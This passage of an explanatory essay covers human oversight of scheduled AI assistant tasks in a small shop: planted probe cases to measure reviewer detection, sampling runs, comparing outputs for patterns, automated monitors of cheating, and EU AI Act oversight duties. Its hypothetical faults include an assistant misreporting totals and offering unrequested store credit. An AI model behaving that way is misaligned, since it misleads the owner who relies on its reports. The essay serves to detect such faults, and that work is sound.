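Because real threats are rare, airport scanners project images of weapons onto the X-rays of real bags. When a screener reports one, the system reveals that it was a test. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in a laboratory with 102 students, who searched for a letter T among Ls. One display in ten contained a T. Mixing 50 extra displays known to contain a T into 250 ordinary ones helped the students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with no significant rise in false alarms.

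The benefit was narrow. When participants had to look for two different letters, they improved most at finding the one that appeared more often in the planted displays. If a shop plants only wrong totals, its reviewer will get better at catching wrong totals but not at noticing promises the shop can't keep.

Other evidence is less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study that tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and these also increased false alarms. According to the full title of *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases didn't improve detection beyond what two separate readers achieved. A second reader is expensive in a hospital, but the shop's bookkeeper may already be available to do this.

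Independently of this, planted cases can be used to measure *d*. Once or twice a month, a colleague changes a figure or a sentence in the copy the owner is about to review, never in the one the staff use, and tells her afterwards. If she catches six out of ten, her *d* is about 60%. Ten cases give only a rough estimate, but it is better than relying on how confident she feels. The true figure could be between about 26% and 88%, so if she reviews one run in five, the mean delay could be between roughly 6 and 19 runs.

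The shop can test the assistant in the same way, by sending the inbox a complaint that the assistant should leave for the owner. A shop needs both tests, because even a perfect reviewer finds faults late if she reads few runs, and she gets very little practice at finding them if the assistant rarely makes mistakes.

### The advice to review every run

Anthropic warns Cowork users against scheduling messages and other consequential actions. It also tells them to review the output of scheduled tasks after each run, start with low-risk jobs such as summaries, and pause tasks they no longer need. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* (August 2026), a guide for the US university's own users, repeats the advice to review each run.

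Checking a daily summary is quicker than writing one, so an owner can review the runs and still save time. If a summary takes 20 minutes to write by hand and eight to check properly, an owner who checks all 250 in a year saves 50 hours. If she checks one in five, she saves about 77 hours and doesn't have to deal with the task every day, which is the reason people schedule tasks.

The objection is much stronger for replies to customers, the job she would most like to hand over. To check a reply, she has to read the customer's email and look up the order, which is most of the work of writing the reply. Reviewing all 20 replies each day would therefore save her little time, and following Anthropic's other advice, not to schedule such messages at all, would save her none.

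This is unavoidable at high volume. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the amount of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. A shop owner would run out of hours in the same way, even though the shop's work isn't research.

Anthropic's advice is right for the first few weeks of any task, and it stays right for actions that can't be undone. But when a summary task has been going well, reading every run indefinitely is a poor use of attention, and most people will quietly stop anyway. The software practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues studied already adjust their scrutiny to how much they trust the agent and how important the task is, but also to how rushed they are. Choosing a fixed sample of runs in advance at least means that how much people check doesn't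 depend on how busy they are.

### Comparing runs with one another

A reviewer can also compare a scheduled task's outputs with each other, which tells them little when the requests are all different. The shop's summary has the same form every morning, so the owner can put a month of summaries in a spreadsheet and look for patterns.

Suppose that in January the reported totals fall short of the dashboard's by $80 on Monday, nothing on Tuesday and $35 on Wednesday. Monday's gap alone might be a late correction. After three days, adding a column for refunds shows that the gap equals the refunds each time, which makes the cause plain. Replies can show patterns too. One reply offering store credit for a late parcel looks generous, but 15 of them, all sent since the vendor changed the model, look like a fault.

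A second model could do much of this reading if someone measures how much it misses. When AISI used an automated monitor to look for cheating, it tested the monitor on examples that people had identified by hand. It still treats the monitor's counts as a minimum.

Comparing runs can miss two kinds of problem. A fault that has been there since the first run will appear in every run, so the owner can find it only by checking the original data. Slow changes are also hard to see from one week to the next, so the owner should compare this month with a month she has checked thoroughly, as well as with last month. Even so, these comparisons recover some of the oversight lost in a standing delegation, and they improve as the runs accumulate.

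### Who has to do the monitoring

Under Anthropic's safety guidance, users remain responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf, explicitly including scheduled tasks, messages, purchases and changes to data. Dartmouth gives its users the same warning. This is a reasonable starting point, since users choose the task and the access it gets. But they can only monitor what the product lets them see, and the vendor decides what goes into the run record and who can export it. If the vendor leaves out the model version, for example, users cannot recover it.

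Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to notice anomalies, override the system and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to competent people, monitor how the systems operate, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most high-risk uses, but the European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, so businesses should check which date is now in force.

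Running on a schedule doesn't normally make an ordinary assistant high-risk, because the classification depends mainly on what people use it for. Summarizing a shop's sales and answering questions about parcels would not usually count as high-risk uses. If the shop's owner had the same assistant rank job applicants every Monday, that probably would count, since recruitment is on the Act's list. She might then also take on some of the provider's duties.

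The Act therefore won't make most small shops appoint a reviewer. In a shop with five staff, each can easily assume that someone else reads the records. The owner should name one person to read them and another to cover holidays, because the assistant will still start work at 8:00 when the first person is away.
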